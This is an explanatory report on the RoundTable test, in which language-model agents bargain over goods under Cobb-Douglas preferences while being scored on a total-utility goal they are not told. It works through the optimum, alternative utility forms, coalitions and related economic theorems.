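# Language-model agents dividing goods in a Cobb-Douglas economy without being told the group's goal

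## What the test asks of the agents

In their RoundTable study, published in November 2024 and revised in 2025, Cho and colleagues tested groups of AI agents on an exchange problem. In these problems, which are common in introductory economics, a fixed stock of goods has to be divided among parties who want different things. Each agent knows its own preferences and is instructed to serve them. The experimenters grade the group on the sum of what all the agents get out of the division, but they don't tell the agents this. The test therefore measures how well the group does when each agent works for itself.

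### Agents, goods and preferences

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) chooses the actions. Ordinary software gives the model a text containing its instructions and the history so far, the model writes a reply, and the software carries it out. The agents in this test can only send messages, propose ways to divide the goods, and vote, whereas many other language-model agents can fetch web pages or click buttons. Cho and colleagues use the same model for every agent in a group, so the agents differ only in their starting preferences.

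Economists call the setting an exchange economy. Serrano and Feldman (2012) explain in *An Exchange Economy* that such an economy has no production, so the goods already exist and the only issue is how to distribute and consume them. An allocation specifies how much of each good each agent gets. In the usual textbook version, every consumer starts with some goods and trades them, often at market prices. RoundTable has no prices, and its agents own nothing at the start. The group decides the allocation, and an agent that dislikes how the talks are going has no goods of its own to keep if it leaves.

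To say how well an agent does under an allocation, one needs a utility function, a formula that turns a bundle of goods into a number and gives higher numbers to bundles the agent prefers. The test uses the Cobb-Douglas form, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who used it in a 1928 paper on production. It multiplies the quantities together after raising each to a power. For two goods in quantities $x$ and $y$:

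$$u(x, y) = x^{a}\,y^{b}$$

The exponents $a$ and $b$ are the preference weights, which measure how much the agent cares about each good relative to the other. In this test, an agent's weights always sum to one. With equal weights of 0.5, the utility is the square root of the product of the two quantities, so 4 units of one good and 9 of the other give a utility of 6. Doubling both quantities doubles the utility to 12.

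Two features of the formula are important later. First, an extra unit of a good is worth more when the agent has little of it. An agent with 4 units of one good and 9 of the other gains about 0.7 utility from one more unit of the first, and about 0.3 from one more unit of the second. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for aligning AI assistants, uses this property in an unrelated setting. Its two "goods" are the user's welfare and the assistant's, and a gain in one counts for more when the other is already large. Second, an agent with none of one good has zero utility, even if it has a thousand units of the other, so it needs some of every good, including those it barely cares about.

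### Efficient allocations and the best total

Suppose two agents divide 10 apples and 10 loaves of bread. The first puts a weight of 0.8 on apples and 0.2 on bread, and the second has the opposite tastes. An even split gives each agent 5 apples and 5 loaves, for a utility of 5. If the second agent then trades 3 apples for 3 of the first agent's loaves, the first has 8 apples and 2 loaves and the second has the reverse, which raises both utilities to about 6.06.

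*Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of CORE Econ's free economics textbook, uses the term Pareto improvement for a change like this, in which at least one party gains and nobody loses. An allocation is Pareto-efficient when no Pareto improvement is feasible, so the even split in the example is not Pareto-efficient.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. If the first agent gets all the apples and all the bread, its utility is 10 and the other agent's is 0. This allocation is Pareto-efficient because nobody can help the second agent without taking something from the first. Yet its total utility, the sum over both agents, is 10, the same as the even split. The swap reaches about 12.1, the highest total possible with these goods, which makes it the joint optimum. A joint optimum is always Pareto-efficient, because helping one agent without hurting the other would raise the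 total, but a group can settle on an efficient allocation whose total is far below the optimum. The experimenter measures the share of the optimum, which is the total the group reached divided by the best total available. The even split and the allocation that gives everything to one agent both score 82 percent.

Economists don't always accept adding up different agents' utilities. Much of consumer theory uses utility numbers only to rank bundles, and doubling all of the first agent's numbers would leave its choices unchanged. But it would shift the joint optimum toward that agent. Cho and colleagues in effect put all agents on a common scale, since with weights that sum to one, 100 units of every good are worth exactly 100 to any agent. That seems a reasonable convention for an experiment, though the "best" total is best only under that convention.

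### The RoundTable version

The main version of the test has three agents and three goods, with 100 units of each good. Every agent puts a weight of 0.8 on a different good and 0.1 on each of the other two. If an agent's favourite is the first good, and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the amounts it receives, its utility is:

$$u = g_1^{0.8}\,g_2^{0.1}\,g_3^{0.1}$$

Since each agent has a different favourite good, the group gains a lot when each agent gets most of its favourite. But if each agent takes all 100 units of its favourite, it has none of the other two goods, and all three agents score 0. A good allocation gives each agent a large amount of its favourite and a small amount of the other two. The best possible total score is about 158.

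Nothing is allocated at the start. The agents then go through ten rounds of three phases each. First, they all send a message at the same time. Then each agent can propose an allocation or keep its previous proposal. Finally, they vote on the proposals and the allocation the group last approved, and a voting rule such as majority decides which becomes the group's current allocation. If no proposal wins, the previous decision stands. The allocation in force after the tenth round is final.

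Each agent sees how many agents and goods there are, how much of each good exists, and its own utility function, but not the other agents' functions. The prompt describes the exercise as a collaboration but gives each agent the goal of maximising its own function.

### Hidden preferences and a hidden objective

An agent in this test doesn't know what the other agents want, and it doesn't know that the experimenter is grading the group on total utility. An experimenter can reveal either fact without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because RoundTable withholds both.

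An agent can ask the others what they like, and they are free to answer truthfully or to distort their answers. Asking won't reveal the group's objective, because no agent has been told what it is. An agent can only guess the objective or suggest, unprompted, that the group aim for a high total.

The trading game in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) is simpler than RoundTable in some respects: it has two agents, each starting with its own stock of two resources, and every unit of a resource has a fixed value to an agent, so utilities are plain sums. The researchers varied how much they told each agent about the other's preferences before the talks began, but never told the agents the group's objective. One condition disclosed nothing, another disclosed which resource the counterpart valued more, and the most open one disclosed the counterpart's exact values. In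 every condition the prompt made the agent's own utility its "sole objective", while the researchers scored the combined gains.

More disclosure did not reliably increase the agents' combined gains. Disclosing exact values instead of rankings lowered the gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum, and raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72 to 86 percent. An agent that knows exactly what a trade is worth to the other side can more easily find good trades, but it can also more easily work out how much it can demand before the other side refuses, so the agents also need to care how the group does.

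*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse case, in which the agents have a common goal but each has only part of the relevant information. In one problem, for example, the agents plan a menu after seeing different facts about the ingredients and the guests. All the agents share one reward, so none has a reason to withhold information. Dividing the information still lowered performance. In a task-allocation problem with three agents, groups of GPT-5.1 averaged 80 percent of the best possible reward, while a single copy of the model given all the information at once averaged 92 percent.

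Telling agents the group's goal does not guarantee a good group result either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed ten agents to maximise the revenue of the whole system and let them pass along information that others needed without penalty. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, and groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent. These are 2025 models and the game involves no division of goods, so the percentages don't apply to RoundTable. An agent that withholds information in that game is going against its instructions, whereas a RoundTable agent that holds out for more of its favourite good is following them. If the total suffers in RoundTable as a result, that is not evidence of disobedience.

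### Why grade agents on a goal nobody gave them

The test roughly matches what happens when different people send agents to bargain for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell personal belongings for them in an office marketplace. Over a week in December 2025, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, without checking with anyone before agreeing to a price. Each agent worked for one person, and none was responsible for getting the goods to whoever wanted them most, though anyone running such a market would like to know whether that happened.

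The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a larger version of this setting, in which agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, share resources and negotiate agreements. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) calls such an environment an "LLM-agent market" and cautions that free negotiation in natural language need not produce stable or efficient allocations. One way to test whether it does is to hide the group objective, leave the agents to pursue their own interests, and measure how much of the available total they reach.

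A real marketplace is a poor place to measure how close agents come to the best total, because nobody knows what that total is. The Claude agents in Project Deal learned people's tastes from interviews of under ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. A Cobb-Douglas formula removes this source of error by giving the agent an exact statement of what it is supposed to want, and it lets the experimenter calculate the best total.

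A score based on total utility ignores who gets what. Anthropic also ran versions of the marketplace in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some of the employees and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented others. The same broken bicycle sold for 38 dollars when Haiku sold it and 65 dollars when Opus did, to the same buyer. If a dollar counts equally for everyone, the extra 27 dollars is a gain to the seller and an equal loss to the buyer, so total utility doesn't change. In surveys afterwards, people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage.

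The best-known result on this test dates from 2024, when groups of three agents running gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, usually ended near 80 percent of the optimum. Models have improved greatly since then, and there is some evidence of how that affects bargaining. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models and found that more capable agents raise the joint efficiency of the outcome but also extract more from weaker counterparts. Their games were item allocation, treaty bargaining and participatory budgeting, so the study doesn't update the 80 percent figure, but it does suggest that as models get stronger, a group's total can rise while its members share that total less equally.

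## Building the economy and computing the best total

The experimenter has to work out the best possible total before scoring any run. For the main RoundTable economy, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this takes a few lines of algebra. The working and the tables were calculated from the utility formula for this report, not taken from the RoundTable paper.

### Finding the joint optimum

Suppose the agents begin with an even split, so that each holds 33.3 units of every good. Each has a utility of 33.3, and the total is 100. Whether a transfer would raise that total depends on marginal utility, which is the extra utility per unit from a very small addition to what an agent holds. For a Cobb-Douglas function, the marginal utility of good $k$ is its weight $a_k$ times the agent's utility, divided by the quantity held:

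$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial g_k}=\frac{a_k\,u}{g_k}$$

Under the even split, an agent's marginal utility is 0.8 for its favourite good and 0.1 for each of the other two. If the second agent passes a little of the first good to the agent that favours it, the recipient gains 0.8 per unit and the giver loses 0.1, so the total rises. The same is true of similar transfers between any two agents.

The gains shrink as the transfers continue, because each agent has more and more of its favourite and less and less of everything else. To find the stopping point, one can use the fact that the three agents' situations mirror each other. Let each agent hold $x$ units of its favourite good while the other two agents share the remaining $100-x$ units equally. Each agent's utility is then:

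$$u(x)=x^{0.8}\left(\frac{100-x}{2}\right)^{0.2}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to differentiate, and the maximum stays in the same place. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$\frac{0.8}{x}=\frac{0.2}{100-x}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=80$$

So each agent gets 80 units of its favourite good and 10 units of each of the others. Its utility is $80^{0.8}\times10^{0.1}\times10^{0.1}\approx52.8$, and the three agents' total utility is about 158.3.

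This allocation is the best of the mirror-image ones, and the marginal utilities show that no lopsided allocation beats it either. An agent with 80 units of its favourite good and 10 of each other good has a marginal utility of $0.8\times52.8/80=0.528$ for the favourite and $0.1\times52.8/10=0.528$ for each of the others. A little more of any good is therefore worth the same to all three agents, so no small transfer can raise the total.

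This peak is also the global maximum, because the total utility is concave. Cobb-Douglas utility with weights that sum to one is concave, so a mixture of two bundles gives at least as much utility as the same mixture of their utilities. The sum over the agents is therefore concave too. If a distant allocation had a higher total, a small step toward it would raise the total, and no small step does.

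A second proof avoids calculus and is handy for checking other economies. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Applied to $g_1/0.8$, $g_2/0.1$ and $g_3/0.1$, with the agent's preference weights as the weights, this gives:

$$g_1^{0.8}\,g_2^{0.1}\,g_3^{0.1}\;\le\;0.8^{0.8}\times0.1^{0.1}\times0.1^{0.1}\times(g_1+g_2+g_3)\;\approx\;0.528\,(g_1+g_2+g_3)$$

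An agent can get at most 0.528 utility per unit of goods, whatever mix it holds, so total utility from the economy's 300 units can't exceed about 158.3. An agent reaches the limit only if it holds the goods in the proportions 8 to 1 to 1, and using up all three stocks in those proportions requires giving each agent 100 units. The joint optimum is therefore unique. It gives every agent a utility of 52.8, compared with 33.3 under an even split.

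### How other allocations score

| Each agent's holdings (favourite / other / other) | Total utility | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 (even split) | 100.0 | 63.2% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 130.6 | 82.5% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 144.5 | 91.3% |
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 154.3 | 97.5% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 (joint optimum) | 158.3 | 100% |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 151.5 | 95.7% |
| 99 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 103.1 | 65.1% |
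| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One agent gets everything | 100.0 | 63.2% |

The even-split figure has some empirical support, since Cho and colleagues report 63 to 64 percent for groups of gpt-3.5-turbo agents that divided the goods almost equally.

The total changes slowly near the optimum. Any mirror-image allocation that gives agents between 65 and 90 units of their favourites reaches at least 94 percent, so a group can score in the high nineties by agreeing on a round number like 70, without anyone solving the problem. We can learn a lot from the difference between 63 and 90 percent about whether the agents discovered that they want different things, but we learn little from the difference between 96 and 99, and I would not rank models on it.

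Past 90 units the total falls steeply, and at 100 it drops to zero, because every agent then lacks two of the goods. The first small amounts of those goods raise an agent's utility more than anything else it could receive, but an agent that looks only at the weights could easily miss this, because a weight of 0.1 makes them look negligible. If each agent gives up a single unit of its favourite, half to each of the other two agents, everyone's utility rises from 0 to 34.4, which is higher than under the even split.

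Even a group that communicates well can fall into this trap. Three agents might truthfully share their favourites, notice that they don't clash, and agree that each should take all of its own. They would end with the lowest possible total despite having learned what they needed to know about each other, whereas a group that exchanged no information and divided everything equally would get 63 percent. An agent can see from its own utility function that the proposal gives it zero utility, without knowing anything about the others. If a group falls into the trap, probably nobody did the calculation before voting.

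### Larger groups and different weights

The derivation carries over to $K$ agents and $K$ goods. Each agent again has a different favourite with a weight of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is spread equally over the other $K-1$ goods. At the joint optimum each agent holds 80 units of its favourite and $20/(K-1)$ units of each other good, for a utility of:

$$u=80^{0.8}\left(\frac{20}{K-1}\right)^{0.2}$$

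The best total is $K$ times this.

| Agents and goods | Units of each other good | Utility per agent | Best total | Even split as share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60.6 | 121.3 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 52.8 | 158.3 | 63.2% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 48.7 | 194.7 | 51.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 45.9 | 229.7 | 43.5% |

The even split always totals 100, because each of the $K$ agents gets $100/K$ units of every good and therefore a utility of $100/K$. The best total grows with the group, because a larger group has more goods and, for each good, an agent that especially wants it. Comparisons across group sizes need to account for this, since a score of 60 percent is slightly worse than equal shares for three agents but clearly better than equal shares for four.

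An experimenter can also adjust the weight on the favourite good. With three agents and a weight of 0.5, an even split reaches 94 percent of the optimum, so a group that divided the goods evenly without discussing preferences would score very well. The even split reaches 86 percent at a weight of 0.6, 76 percent at 0.7, and 49 percent at 0.9. RoundTable uses 0.8, which leaves a wide gap between the even split and the best total while keeping the optimal amounts of the less-favoured goods large enough that an agent might plausibly propose them.

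With irregular weights, such as randomly drawn ones, the shortcut through mirror-image allocations doesn't work. A standard numerical solver will still find the optimum, because the total is concave and so has no lower peaks to get stuck on. But the optimum may leave an agent with nothing. Suppose three agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. Two are specialists with opposite weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the third puts 0.5 on each good. By the inequality used earlier, a specialist can get up to 0.606 utility per unit of goods, while the third agent can get at most 0.5. The highest total, about 121, therefore requires giving all the goods to the specialists.

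The third agent gets nothing at that optimum because its tastes are balanced. Scoring self-interested agents against it therefore marks them down for giving the third agent anything. The RoundTable weights avoid this because every agent has the same pattern of tastes and only the favourite good differs. Anyone who changes the weights should check the optimal allocation as well as its total before running any groups.

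### Why the agents must want different things

Cho and colleagues considered and rejected two other sets of preferences, "symmetric" and "uniform", each of which gave all the agents the same preferences. The agents usually proposed an even split, which already gives close to the best total when preferences are shared, so discussion could improve the total only a little.

The problem is worse if the identical weights sum to one. Doubling an agent's goods then doubles its utility, and more generally an agent that gets a share $s$ of every good has $s$ times the utility of the whole stock. Since the shares add up to one, the total is the same for every proportional division. With 100 units of each good, it is always 100, whether the agents take a third each, one takes half and the others take 30 and 20 percent, or one takes everything. Because the utility function is concave, no other division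 gives a higher total. A group of generous agents and a group dominated by one greedy agent would therefore both score 100 percent, and the score would give almost no information about either group.

The weights that Cho and colleagues print for the symmetric set don't quite fit this description, because they sum to about 0.933 instead of one. The less-favoured goods each get an exponent of 0.2 divided by three, where the main set uses 0.2 divided by two. Doubling an agent's goods therefore less than doubles its utility, so spreading the goods over more agents raises the total. The even split becomes the only optimum, with a total of 79.2. Giving everything to one agent yields 73.6, or 93 percent of that.

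I suspect a misprint, since dividing by two would match the main set. The decision is the same either way, because equal shares are optimal with either exponent. Anyone reusing the symmetric set for another purpose would need to settle the exponent first and recompute the best total.

### The additive alternative

Many recent bargaining tests with language models, including the trading game of Erdogan and colleagues, use additive utility, where each unit of a good has a fixed value and utility is the sum of these values. So the hundredth apple is worth as much as the first, and a reader can check any outcome by hand.

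In the joint optimum, each good goes entirely to the agent that values it most, because each unit adds to the total the value its holder places on it. If two agents tie for the highest value, they can divide that good in any way without affecting the total.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe a small example in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. Giving all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second yields a total value of 400, while an even split yields 300, or 75 percent of the best total. The 75 percent follows from the example's design and does not measure any model's performance. Albayaydh and Zhao chose the values so that the fair-looking division would not be the efficient one.

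The same two-to-one tastes produce a much easier test in Cobb-Douglas form. With weights of two thirds and one third, the best total is 105.8, and the even split reaches 94 percent of it. Agents gain less from specialising when they need some of both goods. This is part of the reason RoundTable needs weights as extreme as 0.8 and 0.1, while an additive test can use milder differences.

If three agents each take all of their favourite good and none of the others, they score zero in the Cobb-Douglas economy. The same allocation would be optimal, with a total of 240, if RoundTable kept its weights but treated them as additive values per unit. In that additive version, the 80/10/10 allocation would score 82.5 percent of the optimum and the even split 41.7 percent.

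In other additive settings, the best total also lies at an extreme. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark in which language-model buyers and sellers negotiate contracts. The price cancels out of their combined utility because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The combined utility is linear in each of the remaining continuous terms, so the best contract sets each one at a limit of its permitted range. For these terms, the agents have to learn which limit is better, but they never have to find an amount in between.

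The calculation is more complicated when players already own goods. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave each of three players 10 chips of every colour. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, while each player's values for the other colours were private and ranged from 10 cents to a dollar. The researchers computed the best total with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear limits, and required that nobody end up worse off than at the start.

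A made-up case under these rules shows the effect of the requirement. Suppose there are only red and green chips, and the three players value a red chip at 20, 40 and 90 cents. The total is highest when the third player gets all 30 red chips. But the first player would want at least 2 dollars for its red chips and the second at least 4, and the third has only 10 green chips, worth 5 dollars, to pay with. It can buy all of the first player's red chips and, if fractions are allowed, 7.5 of the second's. The best total gain over the starting position is then 10.75 dollars, compared with 12 without the requirement.

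RoundTable needs no such condition, because the agents own nothing at the start and can't do worse than zero. Even if an experimenter guaranteed each agent the value of an equal share, the optimum wouldn't change, because it already gives every agent more than that.

### Which form to use

Additive utility is easier to explain and calculate with, which matters if a low score is supposed to reflect poor bargaining rather than poor arithmetic. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 language models on microeconomics questions, some in both Cobb-Douglas and linear versions. Models that did well on basic exponent questions, relative to their overall accuracy, tended to have a smaller performance gap between the two versions. The correlation was 0.77, which suggests that a good part of the extra difficulty of the Cobb-Douglas questions lay in handling exponents.

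One of the errors they found arose when they asked models to plan a person's spending over time, using a utility function with diminishing returns. GPT-4o used a formula better suited to linear utility 43 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 11 percent. An agent that made the equivalent mistake in RoundTable would treat its weights as values per unit and therefore choose full specialisation.

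The 27 models are old and were answering multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Current frontier models are unlikely to get an exponent wrong. But gpt-4o-mini, which produced the 80 percent result on RoundTable, was one of the 27. Some of the 20 percent shortfall may have come from failures to calculate, though the score alone doesn't show how much. Anyone testing small, cheap models today has the same problem.

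An additive design also lets the experimenter control precisely how often each agent can benefit at the group's expense. Erdogan and colleagues built 90 markets in which an agent could sometimes increase its own gain by proposing a trade that lowered the combined gain but still left the other side better off than no trade. The first agent had more of these opportunities in a third of the markets, the second agent had more in another third, and the two had equal numbers in the rest. The researchers could set these numbers before running any model because each unit has a constant value. With Cobb-Douglas utility, the value of a trade depends on what each side already holds, so the opportunities change during the negotiation.

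Additive games have a simple optimum, but it can still be hard for players to reach. In the three-colour version of the chip game, Qian and colleagues found that human groups captured 59 percent of the best possible gain and groups of agents running 2024 language models captured 62 percent. The players had to find good trades one at a time without knowing each other's values. These percentages count only gains over the starting holdings, so they aren't comparable to RoundTable scores.

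Cobb-Douglas utilities suit this experiment because they give the agents more to discover. In an additive version of RoundTable, the agents would only need to find out who likes each good most, and one honest message from each would be enough. In the Cobb-Douglas version, they must also work out how much of its favourite good each agent should give up. Neither of the two obvious rules, splitting every good equally or giving all of it to the agent who likes it most, comes close to the best total. Cobb-Douglas also describes many real preferences better. A household that cares mostly about housing still needs food, and a research team that mainly wants computing time needs data to make much use of it.

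An experimenter who can do twice as many runs should test both additive and Cobb-Douglas utility with the same weights. If a group does well with additive utility but badly with Cobb-Douglas, its agents have probably learned each other's preferences but mishandled the quantities. If it does badly with both, the problem is more likely the talks themselves, or agents holding out for more than the others will grant.

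## Whether self-interested agents can reach a goal they are not told

Nobody asks the agents to maximise total utility, so they will reach the maximum only if pursuing their own utility leads them there. It can in the RoundTable economy, where every agent gets 52.8 at the joint optimum and 33.3 under the even split, so three selfish agents holding equal shares would all vote to move to the optimum. But each agent would prefer more than 52.8, and two of them can get it by outvoting the third. These figures are this report's calculations from the utility formula and do not come from the RoundTable paper.

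### Trade at market prices

Suppose each agent owned a third of every good and could buy and sell at going prices. A Cobb-Douglas buyer always spends a fixed share of its income on each good, equal to its preference weight for that good. The agents own the same things, so they all have the same income $W$. Each spends $0.8W$ on its favourite and $0.1W$ on each of the other two. Since every good is the favourite of exactly one agent, total spending on any good is:

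$$0.8W+0.1W+0.1W=W$$

The 100 units of each good therefore sell for $W$ in total, so every price is $W/100$. At that price, $0.8W$ buys 80 units and $0.1W$ buys 10. The market outcome is the joint optimum of 80/10/10, and no other relative prices would match demand to supply. The traders need to know only the prices and their own tastes.

The joint optimum also maximises the product of the three utilities, the criterion John Nash proposed in 1950 for choosing a fair bargain. It does so because it has the largest total utility and gives the agents equal utilities, and three numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal. No agent would want to swap bundles with another, since the other's bundle would be worth only 12.3 to it.

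Market trade's match with the highest total depends on the symmetry of the design. Trade brings agents to agree on how much of one good is worth a unit of another. The highest total also requires that an extra unit of a good add the same number of utility points whoever receives it, which RoundTable's symmetry ensures. The match fails in the earlier example of two specialists and a generalist dividing two goods, where the highest total leaves the generalist with nothing, a division that a self-interested generalist would never agree to. Trade from equal holdings would give the specialists 40.4 each and the generalist 33.3, or 94 percent of the highest total.

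### How much the conflict can cost

Each agent would rather have most of the gains from trade for itself. Suppose one agent gets all of them, leaving the other two no better off than under the even split, and no goods are wasted. That agent gets 78.7 and the others get 33.3 each, for a total of 145.3, or 91.8 percent of the optimum.

This is the lowest total of any Pareto-efficient allocation that leaves every agent at least as well off as under the even split. Because utility is concave, sharing the gains among the agents can only raise the total. So if every agent could insist on its equal share, and the group kept bargaining until no mutual improvement remained, the total would be at most about 8 percent below the maximum, even with very hard bargaining. If agents who could insist on their equal shares scored only 80 percent, they must have stopped while mutual improvements remained.

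RoundTable agents have no such guarantee, since they own nothing at the start.

### Two against one

Under majority rule, two of the three agents can shut out the third. The two do best together when each takes 88.9 units of its own favourite good, 11.1 units of its partner's favourite and half of the remaining good. Each then gets a utility of about 68.2, compared with 52.8 at the joint optimum. The third agent gets 0, and total utility is 86.1 percent of the optimum.

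Two agents can do better than the joint optimum by leaving out the third, but only if they know something about each other's tastes. If they just split every good in half, each gets 50, which is more than under a three-way even split but less than at the joint optimum. Better information can therefore help the agents find the optimum but also make it harder to sustain.

The coalition isn't stable either. The excluded agent can offer one of the partners a deal worth about 71 to that partner and 65 to itself, and both would vote for it. Every allocation except the coalition's leaves two agents with less than 68.2 each, and those two can join up and take 68.2 each. Some pair of agents can therefore always find an allocation they both prefer to the current one. Perfectly selfish agents with full information could go on overturning each other's deals until the tenth round, when the last winning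 pair would keep its gains.

Secret coalitions are impossible in *RoundTable* because the platform shows every message to all the agents, whoever it is addressed to. The results also suggest that complete shut-outs, in which an agent ends with zero utility, were not the norm. Cho and colleagues divided the lowest utility by the highest at the end of each run, and under majority rule this ratio averaged 64 percent over 100 runs. A shut-out has a ratio of zero, so at most 36 runs can have ended in one. The average is still far from equality, which readers could not have learned from the group's total utility alone.

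### Doubling one agent's numbers

Doubling the first agent's utility, as mentioned earlier, doesn't affect its choices but moves the joint optimum in its favour. Here the move is large:

| | Agent 1's bundle (favourite / other / other) | Agent 1's utility, original scale | Each other agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original optimum | 80 / 10 / 10 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Optimum after doubling | 94.4 / 31.7 / 31.7 | 75.9 | 36.3 |

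The equal-holdings market still ends at 80/10/10, because its outcome depends only on preferences. That allocation now scores 94.1 percent. The product of utilities also peaks at the same allocation as before, since doubling one utility doubles the product for every allocation.

Whether selfish agents "reach the group's goal" depends partly on how the experimenter writes down their utilities. Adding up the utilities requires a judgement about how much a point for one agent counts against a point for another, and the experimenter can't infer this from the agents' choices. Sometimes there is a good reason to weight one agent more heavily, for example if it represents a household of six and the others represent single people. But this makes the goal conflict more with the other agents' interests, so the experimenter should expect the same behaviour to score lower.

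The RoundTable scale favors self-interested agents because the gains from trade coincide with the best total. A high score would show that agents can find those gains, but it would be weaker evidence that they could reach the best total in an economy where someone must accept a loss to achieve it.

### "Equilibrium" in the RoundTable paper

In *RoundTable*, Cho and colleagues write that agents in an exchange economy "seek equilibrium", that there are many equilibria, and that one of them gives the highest total. By "equilibrium" they mean a Pareto-efficient allocation, and in that sense their claims about the many equilibria and the highest total are correct.

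Economists normally use "equilibrium" in other senses, such as market equilibrium, which is a set of prices at which everyone's planned purchases add up to the available stock, together with the resulting allocation. RoundTable has one such allocation when the agents start with equal holdings, but it has infinitely many Pareto-efficient allocations, including the three in which one agent owns everything.

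A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Under majority rule, such an equilibrium can be very inefficient. For example, if all three agents vote for the even split in the final round, no single agent can change the result by voting differently, even though they would all prefer 80/10/10. Neither standard meaning of "equilibrium" guarantees that self-interested agents who talk and vote will reach an efficient allocation, though the paper's wording could lead a reader to expect it.

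### What a series of deals can achieve

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, studied agents who reach an allocation through a series of deals instead of a market. Each agent starts with some indivisible items and agrees only to deals that benefit it. Their ability to reach a goal they are not told depends on whether they can also pay each other.

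In one example, the first agent owns an item worth 4 to it and 7 to the second agent. Handing it over raises total utility by 3, and if the second agent pays 5.5, both gain 1.5. Agents can find payments that benefit everyone involved in a deal exactly when the deal raises total utility, so every deal they make raises the total. Trading must end because there are finitely many ways to divide the items, and it can end only at the highest total, because otherwise a profitable deal would remain.

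Without payments, the first agent keeps the item and the total stays at 4. Endriss and colleagues prove that deals that hurt no agent and help at least one will then lead to a Pareto-efficient allocation, whose total may be much lower than the optimum.

RoundTable has no money, so this weaker guarantee is the one that applies. It fits unanimous voting best, since a majority can pass deals that hurt someone. If the agents propose only whole units, the number of allocations is again finite and the proof still holds. The group's final result then depends on the first deal that passes. If this is the even split, and later deals hurt nobody, the group must eventually reach at least 91.8 percent of the optimum. If the first deal gives everything to one agent, no later deal can help the others without hurting that agent, and the group stays at 63 percent.

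These results assume that agents keep finding and accepting beneficial deals, which can be hard to find. Endriss and colleagues show that for almost any complicated deal, however many agents and items it involves, some preferences make that deal necessary for reaching the optimum. If utilities are additive and agents can pay each other, moving one item at a time is enough. RoundTable lets agents propose a complete allocation in one step, so its rules allow complicated deals, but the agents still have to think of them.

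### Private information

Endriss and colleagues also warn that an agent may understate its interest in a deal to get better terms, and that beneficial deals can fail as a result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) give the classic analysis of this problem in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. A seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows its own value for the object but only a probability distribution for the other's. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

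Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no set of bargaining rules can make trade happen exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, if both sides pursue their own interests, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider subsidises them. The proof only has to rule out procedures in which both sides report their values to a broker and have no reason to lie, because every bargaining procedure has an equivalent version of this kind.

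In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two sides name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In the equilibrium they describe, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so a worthwhile trade fails. Trade happens only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. No other rules do better on average in this case. By this report's calculation from the example, these rules capture 84 percent of the possible gains, since the trades that fail are the least valuable.

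The theorem doesn't apply directly to RoundTable, which has three agents, divisible goods, no money and no initial owners. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, studies a closer setting, in which a rule divides a stock of goods according to the agents' reported preferences. He shows that when there are at least as many goods as agents, any rule that always gives a Pareto-efficient result and never lets an agent gain by misreporting must give the whole stock to a single agent.

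Three agents and three goods meet that condition. But Momi allows a wide range of preferences, and a rule might do better if it only had to handle Cobb-Douglas ones. *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with Cobb–Douglas preferences* (Momi, 2013) shows that this restriction doesn't help with two agents, because an efficient rule that is safe from misreporting must still always favour the same agent.

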